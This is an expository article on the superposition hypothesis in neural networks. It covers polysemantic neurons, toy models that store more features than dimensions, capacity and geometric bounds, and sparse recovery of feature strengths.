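# The superposition hypothesis and disentangled representations in neural networks

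## What a feature, a direction and a disentangled representation are

The superposition hypothesis holds that one layer of a neural network can represent more learned concepts than the layer has dimensions, because the concepts lie along overlapping directions and only a few are active at any one time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, proposed it to explain why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. If concepts overlap only because the layer is too narrow, there may be a wider space in which each concept has its own direction. Researchers who found that space could examine the network's concepts one at a time.

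### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The m numbers the layer outputs for a given input are its activation vector, h, which marks a point in m-dimensional space. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, taken after the nonlinearity.

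Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every block reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back. Some blocks are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), and their hidden units are the transformer's neurons. In GPT-2 small, an early open language model, the residual stream is 768 numbers wide and each MLP block has 3,072 neurons.

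There is more reason to expect individual neurons of an MLP to represent concepts than individual coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If you apply any invertible linear map to a vector such as a word embedding (the list of numbers with which a model encodes a word), and apply the map's inverse in the weights that read it, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the vector's coordinates change. So there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which breaks this symmetry and gives training some incentive to align concepts with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, but they find that concepts often don't align with it.

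### Reading a concept from a direction

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues considered three ways to tighten it. Counting any function of the input as a feature seems too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that humans understand count, the definition seems too narrow, since it excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model has discovered but chemists have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that a large enough network would give each property its own neuron, which is close to the point in dispute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,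 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, still lists the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's most significant open questions.

A direction is a line through the activation space, or equivalently a weighted combination of neurons. How far an activation vector extends along it can represent how strongly a feature is present.

Take a layer with m = 2. Suppose the direction for "this text is French" is $w_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the direction for "this text is a question" is $w_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A text that is French with strength 2 and a question with strength 1 then produces

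$$h = 2\,(0.6, 0.8) + 1\,(0.8, -0.6) = (2, 1).$$

Projecting h onto a feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, recovers the feature's strength. This gives exactly 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for French and 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 for the question. The two neurons also hold the values 2 and 1, but only by coincidence. If the text is French with strength 2 and not a question, the neurons hold 1.2 and 1.6, and neither neuron represents French by itself.

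The general form of this picture is the linear representation hypothesis. For d features, write $f_j(x)$ for the strength of feature j on input x and $w_j$ for its direction. The hypothesis is then

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x)\, w_j .$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with slightly different symbols. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it implies both that several concepts together produce the sum of their vectors and that a more intense concept produces a longer vector. Neither claim means that the network as a whole is linear. For example, whether a text is French is a complicated function of its characters, and only the last step, from the strengths to the activation vector, is a weighted sum.

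A decent reason to expect features to be stored linearly is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several. In a famous early example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are stored linearly, and Sharkey and colleagues count the successes of linear probes (classifiers that read a concept from a weighted sum of activations) as evidence for it. They also cite work that refutes the strong version, that all concepts are stored this way, for some models.

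### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The simplest way to read a network would be neuron by neuron, and this works for some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made a detailed case that certain of its neurons detect curves at particular angles. Another neuron in the same network, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one property is called monosemantic.

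Researchers interpret neurons so that they can interpret the weights between them, and polysemantic neurons make this difficult. A strong weight from a wheel detector to a car detector helps explain how the network recognizes cars. But if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered separately. The problem is worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare there, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats widespread polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to interpreting language models by their neurons.

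From their study of a car-detecting circuit, Olah and colleagues guessed that networks spread a feature over many neurons to fit more features into the neurons available, which they called superposition. Others now dispute this reading of the circuit. The guess is now so common that people sometimes treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a polysemantic network as a highly compressed approximation of a much larger monosemantic one. That may be true of real networks, but it doesn't follow from the neurons being polysemantic.

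### Mixed neurons without superposition

The counterexample needs only two features and two neurons. Take a layer whose neurons can go negative, and put feature 1 on the first neuron's axis and feature 2 on the second's. Strengths of 3 and 1 give h = (3, 1), and each neuron is perfectly monosemantic. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, so that $w_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The same strengths give

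$$h = \frac{(3 - 1,\; 3 + 1)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx (1.41,\; 2.83).$$

The second neuron now rises with both features, and the first rises with feature 1 and falls with feature 2. Anyone inspecting the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. But the feature directions are still at right angles, and projecting onto them returns exactly 3 and 1. The two features have two dimensions, so they don't need to overlap. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of axes, while superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

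Rotated directions can even be useful to a network. Since $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, a layer can multiply two numbers using neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. These are the 45-degree mixtures again, and there are still only two inputs.

Superposition proper begins when directions overlap. Go back to the French text and the question, and add a third feature, "mentions a dog", along $w_3 = (1, 0)$. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the third has to lean on at least one of the others. Here it leans on both. An English statement that mentions a dog with strength 1 gives h = (1, 0), and projecting that on the French direction yields 0.6, though nothing in the text is French. That false signal is interference. For directions of length 1, the reading of feature i is

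$$\langle w_i, h \rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j ,$$

where $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$ is the entry-by-entry product from before and the whole sum on the right is interference.

If most features are absent from most inputs, a property called sparsity, few terms of that sum are nonzero at once. Sparsity might make it worthwhile for a network to let feature directions overlap, as they do in the small artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. But overlap alone is too weak a criterion, since one could draw any number of arrows in a plane and call them features. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt therefore requires both that each feature's direction overlap with that of some other feature in the set and that a single decoder be able to recover every feature's strength to within a stated error. There are usually also more features than dimensions,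 but the definition does not require this.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but the converse doesn't hold. If a layer of m neurons stores d features along d nonzero directions and d is larger than m, then some neuron must take part in at least two of those directions. But neurons can be polysemantic whether d is smaller than m, equal to it or larger, so counting polysemantic neurons can't settle whether a trained network uses superposition.

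### Two meanings of "disentangled"

The rotated layer and the crowded layer both look entangled, and the word "disentangle" has served for undoing either.

The older use comes from representation learning, the study of how networks can turn raw data into more useful descriptions. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent aimed to disentangle the factors of variation in data. In their example, a photograph results from light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and their effects get mixed up, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They wanted a representation that separates these factors and discards as little information as practical. They did not require one factor per coordinate, but Bengio moved closer to that in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), where a simple transformation of the representation, ideally of only a few of its elements,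 should be enough to recover a factor.

Much of the field then aimed for representations with one factor per coordinate. The standard tool was the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Researchers hoped that one number would come to control rotation, another lighting, and so on. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, found that this target combined two requirements. Researchers generally agreed that each coordinate should carry at most one factor. They disagreed about whether each factor should occupy only one coordinate, although most recent methods at the time assumed it should.

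Their own definition drops the second requirement. Under it, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under one kind of transformation of the world and stays fixed under all the others. In their example, an object moves around a grid and changes colour. Colour may occupy one dimension or several, and the axes within the position subspace may point in any direction. Some transformations can't be split this way. The three axes of rotation, for example, have to share a subspace, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order.

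In work on language models, researchers try to separate concepts inside a network already trained for another purpose, usually aiming for one concept per direction. The benchmark *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity in the model Llama2-7B, such as the country a city is in, apart from its language. It scores the method by the causal effect of intervening on the isolated part. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests whether one dimension is enough to represent and control a concept, and whether pushing the activations along one concept's direction leaves the model's use of other concepts unchanged. One dimension was often not enough, even for fairly simple concepts.

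The visible difference between the two uses is that one assigns concepts to coordinates and the other to directions. This is partly because the coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to require each one to carry a concept. The number of things to be separated matters more. Work on the factors of images generally assumes a handful of important ones, fewer than the representation has dimensions, and then disentangling them can be as easy as finding the right rotation. Elhage and colleagues ask what happens if the data depend instead on a very large number of rare features, each unimportant alone. When the number of features d is larger than the number of dimensions m, no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate.

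A longer list of directions, called a dictionary, could help. Each activation vector is rebuilt as a sum of a few dictionary entries. The usual way to learn a dictionary is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. Sharkey and colleagues call the entries of a learned dictionary latents, because "feature" already has too many meanings. The distinction is useful because a latent is something the SAE produced, and showing that it matches a feature of the original network requires separate evidence.

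### Where the views part

Researchers hold four views about features and directions. The first is that layers hold more features than they have dimensions, and that a wide enough dictionary can give each feature its own direction. Some opponents of this view hold that individual neurons are already mostly readable, others that many concepts are not single directions, and others that activations alone do not determine which features are the right ones (the problem of identifiability). The four groups disagree about whether trained networks store more features than dimensions, whether larger dictionaries settle on one concept per direction, whether the network uses the directions that dictionaries find, and whether a network can be trained to keep its features separate.

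## How a layer can store more features than it has dimensions

The best-known case for superposition comes from small networks whose features Elhage and colleagues defined themselves, so they didn't have to guess what the features were. They trained each network to compress the features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them, and examined the directions that training had produced.

### The toy model

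Each input is a list f of d feature strengths. Feature i is active with chance p, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network turns the d strengths into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and rebuilds the list from them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of the weight table W is the direction of feature i. The readout projects h onto these same directions, adds a learned constant $b_i$ (the bias) to each result and applies the ReLU. The product $W^\top W$ is therefore a table of all the overlaps $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$. If every feature had a dimension to itself, $W^\top W$ would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

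Training minimizes the squared error, added up over inputs and weighted by importance:

$$L = \sum_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{d} I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2 .$$

The importance $I_i$ sets how heavily the loss weights an error on feature i. It reflects that some features help a real network far more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that classifies dog breeds. Elhage and colleagues varied p, the importances, the sizes d and m, and whether features tended to occur together. They also trained a version without the ReLU as a baseline.

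### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension (d = 2, m = 1). Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the two have opposite directions, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU(h) then estimates the first feature, and ReLU(−h) estimates the second.

| Features active | Chance | h | Readout | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
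| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are active, and then it misses both, so the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as absent gives an expected error of p. With p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 if the features share the dimension and 0.05 if one feature has it to itself. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2.

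This comparison slightly understates how well a dedicated dimension performs. As Shi and colleagues point out, a readout that always outputs the dropped feature's average does better than one that outputs zero. The loss from dropping the feature then falls to p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below 1/3. This changes very little for rare features.

The ReLU is essential here. Suppose the readout has to be linear, meaning a multiple of h plus a constant. The share of the first feature's variance that the best such readout explains is its squared correlation with h:

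$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12 .$$

The p cancels, so a linear readout explains at most half the variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% at p = 0.05. The linear readout's total error is p(1 − p), the same as the error from storing one feature and guessing the average of the other, so sharing gains nothing without the nonlinearity. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that a nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

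The same trade-off governs larger toy networks. Without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues show, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 .$$

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second grows with every overlap, positive or negative, and it is large enough that a linear network never achieves a lower loss by representing more than m features. With the ReLU, if only feature i is active, at strength 1, an inactive feature j adds $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,w_j\rangle + b_j)^2$ to the loss. Negative overlaps then add nothing, and a slightly negative bias also removes the effect of small positive ones, though it weakens real signals. Interference still adds up when several features are active, but such inputs quickly become rare as p falls.

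### Three features in a plane

A layer with m = 2 dimensions has room for three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength t > 0, projecting h onto the three directions gives (t, −t/2, −t/2). The ReLU sets both negative entries to zero, which recovers the original feature values (t, 0, 0) exactly.

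If two features are active at strength 1, the readout returns 1/2 for each instead of 1. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero, so h is the same as for an input with no active features, and no readout that uses only h can distinguish the two inputs. At p = 0.05, two or more of the three features are active on about 0.7% of inputs, and all three on about one input in 8,000.

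### Some overlap is unavoidable, but it can be small

Once d exceeds m, some directions have to overlap, and the Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can get. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, it states that

$$\max_{i\neq j}\lvert\langle w_i,w_j\rangle\rvert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

Shi and colleagues give the idea of the proof. The overlap table $W^\top W$ has d ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d. Since the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least d²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m, spread over the d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal. The largest squared overlap is at least the average of these squared entries.

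For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For a residual stream as wide as GPT-2 small's, with m = 768 and ten times as many features, the bound is only 0.034. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, according to a formula in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025). So the overlap that a wide layer can't avoid is small.

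If one tolerates a fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits this discovery to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993, and adds that directions chosen at random have the property with high probability. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) proves a version with explicit constants: d directions with overlaps no larger than ξ exist whenever

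$$m \ge \frac{6\ln(2d)}{\xi^2}.$$

We can prove this by setting each coordinate of every direction to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ by a coin flip. The overlap of two directions is then a sum of m small random terms that mostly cancel, and the probability that it exceeds ξ is at most $2e^{-m\xi^2/2}$. There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so under the condition on m these probabilities add up to less than 1. Some sequence of coin flips must therefore give directions with no overlap above ξ.

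With m = 768 and ξ = 0.3, this guarantees room for about 50,000 directions. Doubling the width to 1,536 raises that to about 5 billion. Both figures are lower bounds, and the true maximums may be much larger.

These counts don't show that a layer can use billions of features, because they are based only on the overlap between pairs of directions, while a readout adds the overlaps from all active features. If four active features each have an overlap of 0.3 with a fifth that is absent, the fifth reads as 1.2. The number of features active at once, k, also grows as features are added, because it is about pd if every feature has the same fixed chance p of being active. Using limits from the mathematics of sparse recovery, Elhage and colleagues conclude that the number of features in their toy model can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, m, although the constant of proportionality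 rises steeply as p falls.

### What training produces

These arguments show only that good arrangements exist, but in toy networks gradient descent often finds them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, it represented four features as two opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example, and dropped only the least important one. At p = 0.1, it represented all five as a pentagon.

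The same thing happened with 20 features in five dimensions and, rescaled, with 80 features in 20 dimensions. The version without a ReLU kept the m most important features, whatever the sparsity. With a ReLU, the less important features began sharing dimensions as p fell, and the most important ones did so only at lower p.

To see where the changes occur, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, varied p from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. When both features were common, the second went straight from not being stored to having the dimension to itself as its importance rose. When both were rare, they shared the dimension over a wide middle range of importance. The borders between these outcomes were sharp because the best strategy switches abruptly where two strategies'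 losses cross, even though each loss changes smoothly with p and importance. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main experiments before publication. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found an outcome the others had missed. If both features are common and important, the best solution can give them the same direction, so the network cannot distinguish them.

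In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a network with as many dimensions as features did not use superposition at any of seven sparsity levels. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features already shared dimensions at p = 0.7, so they did not have to be very rare. Among networks in which more than m features overlap, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes those that represent every feature from those that leave out a few so that the rest interfere less.

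The networks described so far only store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained one to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 hidden neurons. A clean solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features this way. With p at 0.3 or above, each neuron served a single feature. At p = 0.01, many neurons still did, while others mixed several features of low importance. This mixture closely resembles what researchers find in real networks. At p = 0.001, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

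### Fractions of a dimension

Since features can share dimensions, it's natural to ask how much of a dimension each one gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_{j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2},$$

where the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, a dropped feature has capacity 0, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity in a different form and call it dimensionality. For directions of length 1, it is one divided by the sum of squared overlaps:

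| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the others | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81, twice each | 1/(1 + 3/2) = 2/5 |

In every row the capacities add up exactly to the number of dimensions. The same fractions appeared when Elhage and colleagues trained a layer of 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features. The features' shares of a dimension clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and opposite pairs were the most common shape over a wide range of sparsity. The 30 dimensions had split into small groups at right angles to each other, each holding one of these shapes, so features in different groups did not interfere.

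The shapes deform gradually before they switch to a different arrangement. In a pentagon of equally rare features, making one feature rarer moves its neighbours towards it. When that feature is about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best arrangement becomes two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and leaves out the rare feature.

Capacity also helps explain why features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues treat the m dimensions as a fixed amount of capacity to divide among features. If each addition of capacity helps a feature less than the last, it is best to spread the capacity over many features. If each addition helps more than the last, it is best to give m features a full dimension each and drop the rest. Which case holds depends on how sparse the features are.

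Whether features should share dimensions can be worked out exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, if the features are independent and average zero. Sharing is worthwhile only if a feature's kurtosis κ exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square, and it is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally far from it. A feature that is active with probability p, and takes uniform values around zero when active, has κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

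Above the threshold there is a cutoff λ, which depends on the size of the budget. Features with importance above λ get their own dimension, those below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. The budget therefore explains why features go from dropped to shared to dedicated as importance increases. Greater sparsity widens the sharing range, which runs from about 77% of λ up to λ at p = 0.5 and from about 6% of λ up to λ at p = 0.05.

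The polygons are less general. In the network of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large group in which each can overlap with many others. The size of the groups matters for interpretability, because small separate groups can be rotated until each neuron mixes only a few features, while with one large group, every neuron mixes many. Scherlis and colleagues also found that the borders between the phases move when the activation function changes.

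Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds on how much sharing dimensions can help a nearly identical network whose readout uses an odd power, such as a cube, instead of a ReLU. They measured how far the network's loss falls below that of always answering zero. Without overlap, this improvement is of order pm. With overlap and a cube, it can reach order pm³ if p is below 1/m³ and there are more than m³ features. For m = 100, the improvement is 10,000 times larger, up to constant factors, but only for features that are active less than once in a million inputs. Their construction uses intricate algebra, and they doubt that gradient descent would find it.

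### Features that occur together

Most of the results so far assume that features are active independently, but real features are not. A text that mentions December, for example, is more likely than most to mention Christmas. When Elhage and colleagues made some toy features always occur together, training put them at right angles if there were enough dimensions, because overlapping features interfere most when both are active. If there weren't enough dimensions, training put them side by side, and if the features were also fairly common, it merged each pair into one direction. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension did no harm.

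In these experiments, interference is still mostly a problem to minimize. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can also help. They used the same toy network but replaced the invented features with 10,000 common words from Wikipedia. Each input records which of these words appear in a stretch of twenty consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are still known exactly, but they now co-occur as words do in real text.

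In the trained network, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap positively, so an active "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". The raised reading is correct when the text contains both words. The network hardly recovers "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input, but on real text it recovers more than half of the word's variance, because related words raise the reading. Context improved the reading in 81% of the test samples that contained the word. When similar text doesn't mention the Beatles, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

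Correlations between features change how their directions are arranged. The directions for the twelve months form a circle, with neighbouring months close together, because January occurs more often with February than with August. No month's direction is at right angles to all the others, yet a linear readout recovers 98% of their variance. The limit of one half from the two-feature example doesn't apply, because that example assumed independent features. If d features vary in only m independent ways, a linear readout can recover all of them exactly.

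Such arrangements also need smaller weights. The squared lengths of the directions add up to about m, compared with about d when every feature needs a full-length direction. Prieto and colleagues accordingly found more of this structure in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Words clustered by meaning with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded when there were 800, but returned with weight decay.

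Both kinds of superposition can occur in one network. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed the nonlinearity. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when each kind dominates. But their results make it unlikely that real features are spread as evenly as those in the toy models' polygons, and suggest that the overlap between two related concepts partly reflects how often they occur together.

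### Why toy models can't settle the question for real networks

In a toy network, superposition is the "ground truth", as Elhage and colleagues put it, because the features are the inputs. The columns of W give the features' directions, and researchers can count how many features the network recovers. They have no list of features for a trained language model, so they must propose the features before they can measure any overlap, and the result may depend on which features they propose. For example, the months could be twelve features whose directions overlap, or a single quantity, the time of year, that varies around a circle.

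The toy model also builds in much of what is in dispute. Its hidden vector is a weighted sum of feature directions by construction, so it can't test whether real networks represent concepts that way. Its loss rewards reconstructing every feature, while a language model's training rewards predicting the next token. A language model might therefore drop or merge many properties of its input that a toy network would have to keep. Nobody knows the real values of p or the importances, and Elhage and colleagues list estimating them as an open problem.

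*Toy Models of Superposition* expects superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. It is much less sure about the polygons, which it suggests may be partly a quirk of the toy model. As evidence that superposition carries over, it notes that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more specific and presumably rarer. This fits the toy model but is fairly weak evidence, because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, such as rotation. Shi and colleagues describe another reason, which is that random initial weights can leave several features on the same neuron even when the layer has room for all of them.

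## Why a wider space could give each concept its own direction

If a layer stores its features as h = Wf, the list of feature strengths f is a point in a d-dimensional space where every feature has its own axis. "This text is French" and "mentions a dog" can't interfere in that space because they are separate coordinates. The activation vector h is a projection of that point onto m dimensions, like the flat shadow of a solid object.

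Elhage and colleagues describe the observed network as approximately simulating a much larger one that has the same features, a separate neuron for each feature, and no interference. "Unfolding" the observed network's activations means computing what the larger network's activations would have been.

The larger network would need an axis for each feature but not for each combination of features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks the quantities from smallest to largest as active features, neurons, total features, and combinations of features, with each far smaller than the next. If exactly 20 of 4,096 features are active at once, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ possible combinations, but the larger network would still need only 4,096 axes.

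### What the hypothesis implies

The superposition hypothesis implies only one of the four claims in the larger-network picture, that the wider space exists. The other three are that someone who knows W can compute f from h, that samples of h are enough to find W, and that a network trained with d neurons would give each feature its own neuron.

Even that means little on its own, because arbitrary directions would also define a wider space. The space is interesting only if its axes are the network's own features.

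Computing f from h requires that no two plausible lists of strengths produce the same h. The definition of superposition already requires some decoder that works on average, but it doesn't specify the kind of decoder or how to find it.

Finding W from samples requires assumptions about the data as well. If two features always occur together at equal strength, they contribute only the sum of their directions, so no number of samples can separate them. Uniqueness theorems state how varied the combinations of features must be.

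What a wider network learns depends on how it is trained. A layer with room for all its features can still represent them along directions at 45 degrees to its neuron axes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports polysemantic neurons even in networks trained to have no superposition.

### Reading the strengths when the directions are known

Even if W is known, finding f means solving m equations for d unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. For example, the three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves h unchanged. If only the first two features are active, each at strength 1, then $h = w_1 + w_2$. The strengths that produce this h are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for every t.

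Sparsity can single out one of these solutions. If strengths can't be negative, t must be at least 0, so the total strength, 2 + 3t, is smallest at t = 0. The solution with the smallest total is (1, 1, 0), which is correct. The toy model's ReLU readout returned 1/2 for both features on this input, so h contained more information than the readout extracted.

The general method is called basis pursuit. Among all lists that reproduce h, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

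$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f'} \sum_{j=1}^{d} |f'_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wf' = h .$$

Finding the list with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Minimizing the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) is much easier, and under suitable conditions it gives the same answer.

Iterative methods can find the solution. They first project h onto every direction and apply the ReLU, as before. Then they subtract the current estimate's reconstruction from h, project the remainder, and add the result to the estimate. In the triangle, the first pass gives 1/2 for each active feature, the second 3/4 and the third 7/8, so the error halves with every pass. The third feature's estimate stays at zero. The standard algorithms ISTA and FISTA work roughly this way, with a small threshold at each pass to keep the estimate sparse.

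No method can reliably recover the strengths from h alone when different strengths produce the same h. For example, if strengths can be negative, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same h, and basis pursuit picks the second even when the first is correct.

If two lists each have at most k nonzero entries, their difference g has at most 2k. No two different lists of this kind collide if Wg is nonzero for every nonzero g with at most 2k nonzero entries. This is equivalent to requiring every set of 2k feature directions to be linearly independent. David Donoho and Michael Elad used this uniqueness condition in 2003. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the condition can hold there only for k = 1. In general, it can't hold for k above m/2.

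Checking this condition for a large W is usually intractable, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. The best-known theorems instead use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires W to roughly preserve the length of every g with at most 2k nonzero entries:

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Wg\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

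Emmanuel Candès proved that if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, basis pursuit recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries exactly. If h also contains some noise, the error stays in proportion to the noise. Random directions have the property with high probability once

$$m \ge C\,k \log\frac{d}{k}$$

for some constant C. This result, which Candès, Donoho and others established in the 2000s, is the basis of compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. A single W then works for every possible combination of k features.

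But a trained network's directions are not random. Take two features with directions of length 1 and overlap c, and let g be 1 on one of them and −1 on the other. Then ‖g‖² = 2 and ‖Wg‖² = 2(1 − c), so δ is at least c. A single pair of features that overlap by more than 0.41 therefore violates Candès's condition. Related words such as "December" and "Christmas" do have positively overlapping directions in toy networks trained on real text. When the condition fails, the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery, but recovery may still succeed because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

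### A single linear map needs more dimensions

The next layer of a network and a linear probe both begin with one fixed set of weighted sums, rather than running basis pursuit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation, which means h = Wf, from linear accessibility. Linear accessibility requires a single matrix V of reading directions such that every entry of $V^\top W f$ is within ε of the corresponding entry of f. This must hold for every f with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1.

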